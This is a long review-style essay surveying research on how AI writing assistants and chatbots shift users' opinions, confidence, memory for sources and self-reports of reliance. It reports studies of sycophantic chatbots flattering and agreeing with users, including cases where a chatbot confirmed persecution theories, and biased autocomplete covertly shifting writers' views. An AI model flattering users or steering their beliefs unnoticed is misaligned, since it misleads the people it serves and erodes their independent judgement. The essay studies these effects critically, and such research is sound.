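People could have worked out how much weight they gave each feature by remembering what they chose, without any special access to their thinking. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the same choices to observers and paid them for accurate judgements. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. Morris and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs up all the features, which only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did.

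Both sides can be right, because they studied different kinds of cause. People meant to compare the features of homes shown on the screen, but no shopper meant to consider the position of the stockings. Writing with a biased assistant involves both kinds. Writers can report accurately that they read a suggestion and agreed with it, but they have much less evidence for judging how a run of suggestions affected which ideas came to mind.

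Watching a replay may help writers notice the AI's influence. Some of the 19 writers recognised an influence while watching theirs, and one said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them unprompted. These writers may have inferred the influence much as an onlooker would, rather than gained better access to their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people's reports can also become more accurate because they make better inferences.

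### Warnings before and after

A warning gives people metacognitive knowledge, in this case the belief that a tool may be biased. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers about the bias before they started and told others about it immediately after they finished. Neither approach reduced the shift in writers' opinions.

Press accounts differ on what the warning said. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be of little use against suggestions that are accurate but one-sided. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased. Williams-Ceci says the information did not "reliably" reduce the influence, which does not rule out a small benefit. Such a benefit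 would be hard to detect because the participants were spread over four topics and several conditions.

The experiment measured writers' opinions, not their experience of writing, so it tests only indirectly whether knowing about the bias changed that experience. The result is what one would expect if it didn't. Writers who are warned still have to judge each sentence, and they can't tell from a sentence that seems true whether it is part of a slanted selection. Writers who are told afterwards can't use the information while judging sentences, and to correct for the bias they would have to know what they would have thought without the assistant.

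Warnings have worked better in other settings. The three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a classification task in which the AI made a systematic mistake. In the first two, people followed fewer of the AI's biased recommendations when they were told its error rate or just that it could be wrong. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but they repeated its mistake less often when they later worked alone. People doing a task like this can check the AI's advice against each case, while someone writing an opinion has no such check.

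*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was instructed to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. In a conversation like that, people know what to discount because the arguments come from the chatbot, whereas autocomplete puts the argument inside the writer's own sentence.

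As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help. This changes the writer's behavior as well as their knowledge, and it would give them a record of their earlier thinking to compare with the final text. These experiments did not test this precaution.

### How writing might change an opinion

Autocomplete moved opinions about standardised testing more than reading a list of arguments did. So learning from the AI's good arguments, the simplest explanation for the shifts, does not seem to account for the whole effect. But people read the list once, before they began writing, whereas suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and fitted the sentence they were working on, so repetition or timing might explain the difference. A closer comparison would show people the same arguments at the same moments, beside the text, with no way to insert them.

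Another possibility is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci described three versions of this to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to remove an uncomfortable conflict with what they have written (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their beliefs from reading their own text (self-perception). Or writing about one side may make that side's arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey question (biased scanning).

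The first two explanations remain possible even though opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggested words, because suggestions also affected what people wrote in their own words. In the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people who wrote an essay against their own views changed their opinion if they believed they had chosen freely to write it, but not if the researchers had forced or heavily paid them. If the same holds for autocomplete, writers' sense of control may increase the assistant's influence as well as hide it. Requiring some writers to accept every suggestion would test this, since their opinions should then change less.

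The third version raises the question of whether the changes of opinion lasted. If the survey answers merely reflected what was fresh in people's minds, the effect might fade within hours. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes only once, in a task that took about six minutes on average, and thought the shift was probably temporary. Williams-Ceci's team also tracked only short-term effects, because the gap of several weeks in their second experiment came before the writing. Neither group tested whether the shifts last, or whether they build up in someone who writes with the same assistant every day.

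## Repeated judgements with an AI: how small influences build up

Writers used the biased assistants for only a few minutes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied people over hundreds of quick judgements and found that they gradually adopted an algorithm's bias. The main experiments used simple algorithms instead of chatbots so that the researchers could control exactly how biased the advice was.

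### From people to an algorithm and back

Fifty people looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They gave that answer 57% of the time in the first block and 52% after that, so they nearly lost the bias with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups of faces, its answer was "more sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points.

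The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it predicted "more sad" every time. Nothing in the faces helped to predict these answers, so the network did best by always choosing the more common one, which matched 53% of the answers. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. People's real answers, 63% of which were correct, fell between these extremes.

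Next, 50 new people judged 150 groups of faces on their own and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed.

More importantly, the share of "more sad" first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's judgement of each face, rose from 51% in the first block of 50 to 61% in the last. By then people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's level.

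Other groups saw answers from human partners, who said "more sad" 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot also misled two groups about whose answers they were seeing. The last column shows how much each group's share of "more sad" first answers rose above its baseline.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
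|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

People deferred to answers labelled "AI" about equally often whether an AI or humans had produced them, but they picked up much less bias from the human answers. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor guide to how much they absorb from it. Likewise, in the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among writers who accepted none of the suggested words.

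The network was right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it, so following it was not clearly a mistake. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that learning from an AI one believes to be superior can be "perfectly rational", even if one also learns its bias.

The paper also describes a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into much larger ones. But the face experiment ran the feedback loop only once. To show this effect, the researchers would have had to train a second network on the judgements of the newly biased people and find that it was more biased than the first.

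An experiment with a commercial system gave a similar result. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Fifty people picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces, looked at 100 groups of three Stable Diffusion pictures, and then picked again. White men made up 32% of their choices at first and 38% afterwards. Among 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these biases last.

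### What people thought had influenced them

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated the percentage that moved to the right. They did this alone and then with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. People gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

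With the biased algorithm, people's estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Among 50 others who worked only with that algorithm, the average error reached 5 points and grew by about a point per block. The accurate algorithm reduced people's typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm about 1.1 points higher than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally. Showing that people are unaware of an influence requires this kind of comparison between their ratings and the calculated influence.

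However, the calculation is weaker than it sounds because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy, which have no common unit. One of the two methods divided each change by its baseline, but the average baseline bias was below one point, and dividing by numbers near zero gives unstable results. The other method showed only that each algorithm differed from the other two by a similar amount on its own measure.

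Comparing the biased algorithm with the erratic one avoids this problem. People's estimates became more biased with the biased algorithm, yet they did not rate its influence significantly higher. They may have taken the question to mean how much they had chosen to rely on each algorithm, since on every trial they had set how much its answer would count towards a joint estimate. If so, they may have reported their deliberate reliance correctly and missed only the bias they had absorbed.

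Participants would have found the bias hard to notice. A shift of two points is small compared with a typical error of 15, and nobody told them the right answers. The bias shows up only in an average over many trials, which they had no way to calculate.

### Why drift may be hard to notice

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues cite these experiments in their 2026 framework for long-term use of chatbots. They describe how people and chatbots adapt to each other, a process they call entanglement. People's existing beliefs affect what they ask, and they leave some of the thinking to the AI. The AI fits its replies to what they have said and what they seem to prefer. The exchange becomes smoother, and people may explore fewer alternatives and grow more confident without learning anything new.

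They divide the resulting drift into two kinds. Cognitive drift is a gradual change in beliefs, in how people interpret events, or in how much evidence they want before accepting a claim. Behavioural drift is a change in what people do, such as what they delegate and whether they check the results. Someone might begin by using a chatbot to explore political arguments and end up posting its claims without checking them. Their friends and family might then adopt lower standards of evidence, even if they never use the chatbot.

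People monitor their thinking best when something visibly goes wrong, such as when they argue with a friend or a plan fails. According to Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, human metacognition suits settings where other people disagree and corrections arrive over time. A private conversation with an agreeable chatbot offers few such signals. Each reply differs little from the last, and feelings of ease and confidence make it seem that all is well. To notice drift, people would have to compare how they think now with how they thought weeks ago, which they rarely have reason to do.

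Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call these claims conjectures. They write that "drift is not inherently harmful", because gradual change through repeated conversation can equally be learning. They are concerned about change that nobody notices or manages, and they identify four points where users could intervene. To support the claim that users are unaware of drift, they cite Glickman and Sharot's experiments and a paper by Tankelevitch and colleagues, who argued mainly by analogy from other research.

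The face and dot experiments support only part of the framework, because people adapted to algorithms that did not adapt to them. The algorithms also openly contradicted people, which a chatbot that tailors its replies might rarely do.

### Agreement as a misleading cue

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I'd invented something new*, Forshaw (2026), a cognitive scientist at Harvard, describes falling for it. The chatbot Claude praised her teaching framework and told her that nobody else in the field offered anything like it. She believed this for "a solid five minutes", even though she had instructed Claude to avoid sycophancy. Then she wondered how it could know, since it had not looked at what others were doing.

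Agreement is evidence only if the adviser would have been less likely to agree with a wrong opinion. Suppose someone is 60% sure of an opinion and asks a friend who agrees with 80% of right opinions and 30% of wrong ones. If the friend agrees, the probability that the opinion is right becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

If a second and a third friend, equally accurate and judging independently, also agreed, the chance that the opinion is right would rise to 91% and then 97%. If a chatbot is equally likely to agree with right and wrong opinions, the chance stays at 60% however many times it agrees. People who treat its agreement like a friend's will grow more confident with every conversation without being right more often.

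*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example. A chatbot is likely to affirm a hunch that films are getting longer, and also a hunch that they are getting shorter. Most people ask about only one of these, so they never find out that the chatbot's agreement was no evidence for their hunch.

Ordinary chatbots fall between the friend and the pure flatterer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with and without instructions to put accuracy first. On one set of questions, the model agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time without the instructions and 55% with them. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the model was right 60% of the time without the instructions and 82% with them.

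Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people to find out how a chatbot's agreement affects its users, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people rated their opinion on gun control and how certain they were of it, then discussed the topic with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the chatbot to affirm the person's view or to question it, or had given it no instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. Later experiments added other models and other topics, such as abortion and immigration.

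Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to an agreeable chatbot. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had given both a slant. The social media writers had likewise judged an assistant that shared their view to be balanced.

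In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's opinions and certainty, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. People who learn new facts that support their side have some reason to become surer, but they overlook that the chatbot left out the facts on the other side. "Overconfidence" in the title refers to certainty and flattering self-ratings, neither of which Rathje and colleagues compared with how often each person was right.

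The effect may depend on the topic and the comparison. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the chatbot. The version did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinion, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People more often lost confidence with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and satisfying, and trusted it less.

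In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) tested whether the effects of agreement build up. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, but their certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher than with the neutral chatbot. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. If people had treated every "you're right" as fresh evidence, as in the worked example, their certainty should have risen over the three weeks. It may not have risen partly because a chatbot has fewer one-sided facts to offer about personal dilemmas than about gun control.

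The sycophantic chatbot did seem to make people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts. They rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with people. This small difference could be a case of drift, since someone whose friends seem a little less understanding may not think of the chatbot as a cause. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not report whether participants noticed a change or what they thought had caused it.

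### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experimenters can't ethically encourage serious delusions, so evidence about the worst cases has to come from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had Claude models classify the conversations to protect privacy.

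They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. They called this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations.

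These conversations often followed a pattern like the one Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe. Users asked for validation, the chatbot gave it, and they built on its answer. In some, users developed a suspicion into elaborate theories of persecution, while the chatbot replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In most groups of similar conversations the researchers examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

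Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted, or judged something, against their own values.

Sharma and colleagues take the high ratings to suggest that people's beliefs can become distorted without their awareness. That is plausible, since people who knew a belief was false would no longer hold it. But the contrast with the low ratings comes partly from the method. The classifier often recognised actions against a user's values by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The classifier would mostly have missed users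 who acted against their values without realising it.

The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they could see beliefs escalate within a conversation but not over weeks. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. This doesn't show that individual users drifted, because different people may have given ratings over time, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

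### Does experience correct the problem?

People can learn from experience if they find out when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the AI's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback after each puzzle. Chatbot users seldom get feedback so quickly, and many of their questions have no answer key.

Without feedback, more use may simply make people more comfortable with the tool. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. As the days passed, they rated it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice, even when it had no memory of earlier days.

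Some participants had a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations or had a profile of them. They did not feel closer to it than other participants felt to theirs, and they did not accept more impossible suggestions in a final task. Over five days, then, there was little sign that an AI's adaptation to its user adds to the effect of repeated use. The rate at which people revealed personal information, as counted by the researchers, grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, but these people did not report disclosing more than other participants did. This hints at a change they did not notice, though the difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

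In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants who discussed misinformation with an AI did better while they had its help but showed no lasting gain in skill. Their expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Some of the extra agreement may have been justified, since the AI was helping them reject false claims.

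The study that followed chatbot users longest is also the weakest. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21 respondents in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people dropped out and others joined, so differences between waves don't necessarily mean that anyone changed. The share of respondents using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, but the study had no comparison group and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

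At each wave, respondents also attempted four mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, respondents' confidence that their solution was right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points. They were 14 points less confident that they could prove the solution than that it was right. They apparently sensed that they could not fully check their work but remained too confident in it.

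These figures should also be read with caution. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their solution, while accuracy came from the submitted answers, so the 35-point gap may partly come from comparing different people. The highest accuracy, 95.2%, corresponds to 20 of 21 people, and the lowest, 47.8%, to 11 of 23, so the two may not come from the same wave. Hümmer and colleagues did not follow individuals' accuracy and confidence over time, so they can't tell whether experience improved anyone's self-judgement.

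To detect unnoticed drift, researchers would have to record people's beliefs and checking habits before they start using a chatbot, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that adapts to them, one that doesn't, or no chatbot. They would have to follow participants for months, log their questions and checks, regularly ask them how much they think they have changed, and test them again after they stop using the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people at random and included a group without AI, but their chatbots kept no memory between conversations. Akbulut and colleagues tested a chatbot with a memory, but only for five days, and had no comparison group without AI.

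A record of people's earlier opinions is especially important because their memories of those opinions can shift along with the opinions themselves, as they did within minutes in the social media experiment. Asking people after several months whether a chatbot has changed their minds may therefore reveal little about whether it has.

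## Remembering which ideas and words came from the AI

People who write with an AI may later be unsure how much of the result was their own. To test this, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had people produce ideas and sentences with and without a chatbot and asked them a week later to identify the source of each. Participants made the most mistakes about ideas that the chatbot had supplied but they had put into words themselves, claiming about 62% of these as their own.

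### A memory test one week later

The 184 participants, from Britain and the United States, came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They entered each idea as a few keywords. They had to use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for half of the problems and work alone on the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them. When they used it, they could paste and shorten its text but not type their own.

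A week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones, without the original keywords. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten participants had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

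| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 80 | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80 | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 79 | 89% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people did worse than chance at identifying the source of chatbot ideas that they had written up themselves. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas that it had written up.

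Participants' confidence did little to distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. When both the idea and the sentence were their own, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about where the idea came from than in wrong ones. When the idea and the sentence had different sources, they were about equally confident in correct and wrong answers. Yet their estimates of their overall accuracy were only 12% too high for ideas and 6% for sentences. People can therefore judge their memory fairly realistically overall and still not know which ideas to double-check.

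Zindulka and colleagues conclude that AI use impairs memory for sources, and that people remember better if they use AI for both the idea and the writing or for neither. The second conclusion may result from how people guessed. Someone who assumes that an idea came from whoever wrote the sentence will be right whenever both had the same source. Participants seem to have relied on this assumption. When they had written the sentence, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's, a difference of 30 points. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% and 21%, a difference of 43 points. So they were no better at telling their own ideas from the chatbot's when they had written the sentence themselves, only more likely to claim both.

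The researchers also fitted a model that separates memory from guessing. It estimates that people who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea 39% of the time, and otherwise guessed "AI" 43% of the time and "own" 57%. With equally good memory for both kinds of idea, they would be right about

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.74, or 74%, of their own ideas

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.65, or 65%, of the chatbot's ideas

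The averages in the table are further apart, at 78% and 59%, so people may also have remembered the source of the chatbot's ideas less well. But the model has a single memory value for all of a person's ideas, so it doesn't provide a direct test of this.

How often people recognised a sentence at all is better evidence that AI weakened memory. They recognised 98% of the sentences they had written from their own ideas, and 88% of those the chatbot had written from its own ideas.

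### How people work out where an idea came from

The standard account of such errors comes from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*. Memories do not reliably record their source, so people infer it from remembered details such as how something looked or sounded, when and where it happened, how it felt, and the mental work involved. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday examples of wondering whether one took a pill or only thought about it, and of telling a joke to the person one heard it from.

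Remembering the effort behind an idea is normally a good clue that the idea is one's own. Someone who struggled to find a way of cutting plastic waste may remember rejecting other possibilities, while someone who pasted a chatbot's suggestion has no such memory. But people may forget some of their own effort within a week, so a lack of remembered effort is weak evidence that an idea came from a chatbot. People who had to explain a chatbot's suggestion in their own words will remember that work and may take it as a sign that the idea was theirs.

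This account also fits the finding that people were more accurate about the sentences, which were on the screen. In their comments, 58% of participants mentioned clues in the writing, such as tone, grammar or American spelling. The ideas behind the sentences offered fewer such clues.

This confusion may not be unique to AI, since people also unknowingly claim other people's ideas after brainstorming together. In an older experiment that Zindulka and colleagues describe, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying text from an experimenter, and later misjudged the source of much of the material. Comparing a chatbot with a human partner, or with ideas copied from a website, would show whether the chatbot causes more confusion. It might, partly because it can write about the user's exact topic, in a similar style, beside the user's own document.

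### Forgetting the AI and choosing not to name it

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), people did not credit the AI even though they had just used it, so a missing credit does not show that the writer forgot where the text came from.

In the first of two studies, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3, chose one from three written by GPT-3, and accepted another from GPT-3 without being given a choice. They then uploaded the cards to a blog-style website, where they could enter any name as the author. They also rated whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

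People generally did not feel they owned text the AI had written, but they often did not name the AI as an author. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs. Fine-tuning the model on their own writing did not change this pattern. In a second study, 96 people had help from either an AI or a supposedly human ghostwriter. They attributed more ownership to the supposed human than to the AI, and gave similar reasons for not crediting either one.

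These omissions may not have been dishonest. The name on a postcard usually identifies the sender, and the studies took place before journals introduced rules about crediting AI. The same people might have answered differently if asked about a school essay.

They may also have feared how others would react. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants behaved more antisocially towards people who had used a language model more. Denying any use protected people only partly, because those who merely reported no use were treated worse than those whose records showed none.

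Months after someone writes a document, a journal or court may ask which parts came from AI, as Zindulka and colleagues point out. A saved chat history would help an honest author who has forgotten, but getting an unwilling author to disclose those parts would require a different response.

### What people report about their reliance

Most research on students' chatbot use relies on surveys, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). In one of the more careful questionnaires, by Hossain and Nawmi, students rate 20 statements about academic writing from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements cover four types of reliance. Strategic users plan their use of AI and check its output. Instrumental users give it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dependent users hand over most of the work and accept the result. Dialogic users develop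 ideas with it over several rounds.

Hossain and Nawmi call their validation "multi-source" because they had three experts review the statements, tested whether the answers formed the expected groups, and interviewed 14 students. But they had no chat logs or graded essays. They even measured the outcomes used to check the scale with statements such as "I use generative AI tools to" followed by a benefit. Students with high dependent scores also reported that AI made them feel more capable as writers, but both results were self-reported.

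Students rated themselves favourably, averaging 5.1 for checking AI output and 2.6 for dependence, and only 17 of 382 scored highest on dependence. In the interviews, seven of the 14 students said they used to hand their work over to AI entirely. One explained, "I wasn't learning anything, so I stopped". These students may have changed, or it may be easier to admit to a habit one has given up.

Students who said they checked the AI's output were only slightly less likely to say they accepted it by default (a correlation of −0.09). Hossain and Nawmi see this as a sign that checking and dependence are opposites, but opposites should have a strong negative correlation. The interviews suggest that students may check the output for some assignments and not others, since all 14 interviewees described more than one kind of reliance. If so, we could infer little from a student's average score about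 what they did on a particular essay.

Asking about particular occasions avoids that problem. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made that thinking easier or harder. They reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves. Many described a shift from producing material to checking it and fitting it to their needs.

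The survey measured neither the quality of anyone's thinking nor any change in their ability, although it is often taken to show that AI weakens critical thinking. Someone who trusts a chatbot with a routine email may be right to spend little thought on it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to observe and report their own critical thinking, so they asked about actions that show it, such as checking facts. They first gave participants examples of what might count, which made the question clearer but may also have prompted participants to remember more checking than they otherwise would have.

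Self-reports are still the most direct evidence of some things, such as why the workers skipped a check. Only they could say that they were short of time or did not know the subject well enough to improve the answer. But they could not report the times when they missed an error and never thought of checking.

### Comparing reports with records

Logs can capture behaviour that people forget or don't mention. *RelianceScope* (2026) recorded programming students' messages to a chatbot and took snapshots of their code as they edited it. To catch pasting, the system made an extra record whenever a single edit added more than two characters. The researchers still had to interpret what students did with the replies, and in their fourth round of labelling they agreed on this only 72% of the time.

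A log also can't show what someone was thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who leaves an AI's text unedited may have considered it carefully and found nothing to change. The log would look the same if that person had never read the text.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group to read simple tasks and say whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. This group chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it on 47%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, only about 2% of the first group's answers favoured AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.

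Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realise how much they use AI. But they compared two separate groups, and they asked the first group for their preferences, not for a prediction of their own behaviour. Someone may prefer to add two numbers in their head and still knowingly use a chatbot that is open beside the question. The difference between the groups shows that stated preferences are a poor guide to behaviour. To find out whether users notice their reliance, researchers would have to ask the second group afterwards how often they had used the chatbot and compare the answers with the log.

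Zindulka and colleagues compared each person's answers with a record of that person's work, so their experiment is stronger evidence of unawareness than either survey. But it tested memory after a week, so when they finished writing, people may have known exactly what the chatbot had contributed.

### Does looking things up make people feel more knowledgeable?

Before chatbots, psychologists asked whether people confuse what they know with what they can look up. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, concluded from nine experiments that they do. Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* describes the first experiment, with about 200 Americans. Half searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and half worked without help. Everyone then rated how well they could answer new questions on unrelated topics.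 Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although they had learned nothing about the new topics from their searches.

Fisher and colleagues did not test whether people could answer the new questions, so they showed that confidence rose but not that it was too high. An experiment reported by the British Psychological Society comes closer to showing overconfidence. People who had used Google on one test expected to do better on a second test without it than people who had not used Google, but they did no better.

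Eliseev and Marsh (2023) also found this rise in confidence and narrowed down its cause in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. In four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some people did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before they read, and they were as confident as those who had searched. The previews may have made the explanations seem familiar, and people may have taken that familiarity as a sign of knowledge.

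Writing with the internet's help may also inflate people's ratings of their own answers, but this effect looks weaker. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet, then compared their confidence with independent ratings of their answers. On a seven-point scale, people overrated their finished answers by 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 without. This difference was about a third the size of the one in Pieschl's earlier experiment and statistically significant only in a one-sided test. People also judged themselves more accurately when they saw the scoring criteria beforehand, so some of the overestimation came from having a different idea of a good answer. The experiment tested answers people wrote with the internet's help, whereas Fisher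 and colleagues had asked about knowledge in people's heads.

Both results are separate from the "Google Stroop effect", a 2011 claim that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet. Hesselmann (2020) could not reproduce that effect in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, and two earlier attempts had also failed.

It is uncertain whether chatbots inflate people's sense of their own knowledge in the same way. Chatbots often answer without showing a list of results, so users may not get the previews that raised confidence in Eliseev and Marsh's experiment. The little evidence available suggests that chatbots do not have this effect. People who received GPT-4's advice on planning an event did not become more confident about planning a later one without it. In the first LSAT study, ChatGPT users estimated how many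 problems they would have solved alone. Their estimate was about two problems lower than the number that unaided people in the second study thought they had solved.

### Does it matter whose knowledge it is?

Some philosophers would question whether confusing one's own knowledge with a tool's is a mistake. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the body. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for other people.

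On this view, someone who always has a chatbot available may be right to feel knowledgeable, and it would matter little which ideas they came up with themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* similarly locates some of an AI user's competence in the system. If the person and the chatbot always work together, their combined ability may be what counts.

A chatbot differs from Otto's notebook in ways that Clark and Chalmers thought important. Otto trusts his entries because he accepted each fact when he wrote it down. A chatbot produces new text that its user has never considered, and it may answer the same question differently tomorrow. A collection of answers that the user had checked and saved would be more like the notebook.

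People also need to distinguish their own knowledge from the AI's when they have to work without it. A student in an exam or a doctor in an emergency has to judge what they can do alone, and may have lost some of that skill by relying on AI. The experiments on internet searching concern this kind of judgement, since people who mistake a tool's knowledge for their own can't prepare for working without the tool.

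People may have to answer for their work even when they still have the chatbot at hand. If a lawyer learns that a chatbot invents court cases, they need to know which cases in a brief came from it. A lawyer who mistakenly remembers finding all of them personally will see no reason to check.

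## Software developers who misjudged how much time AI saved

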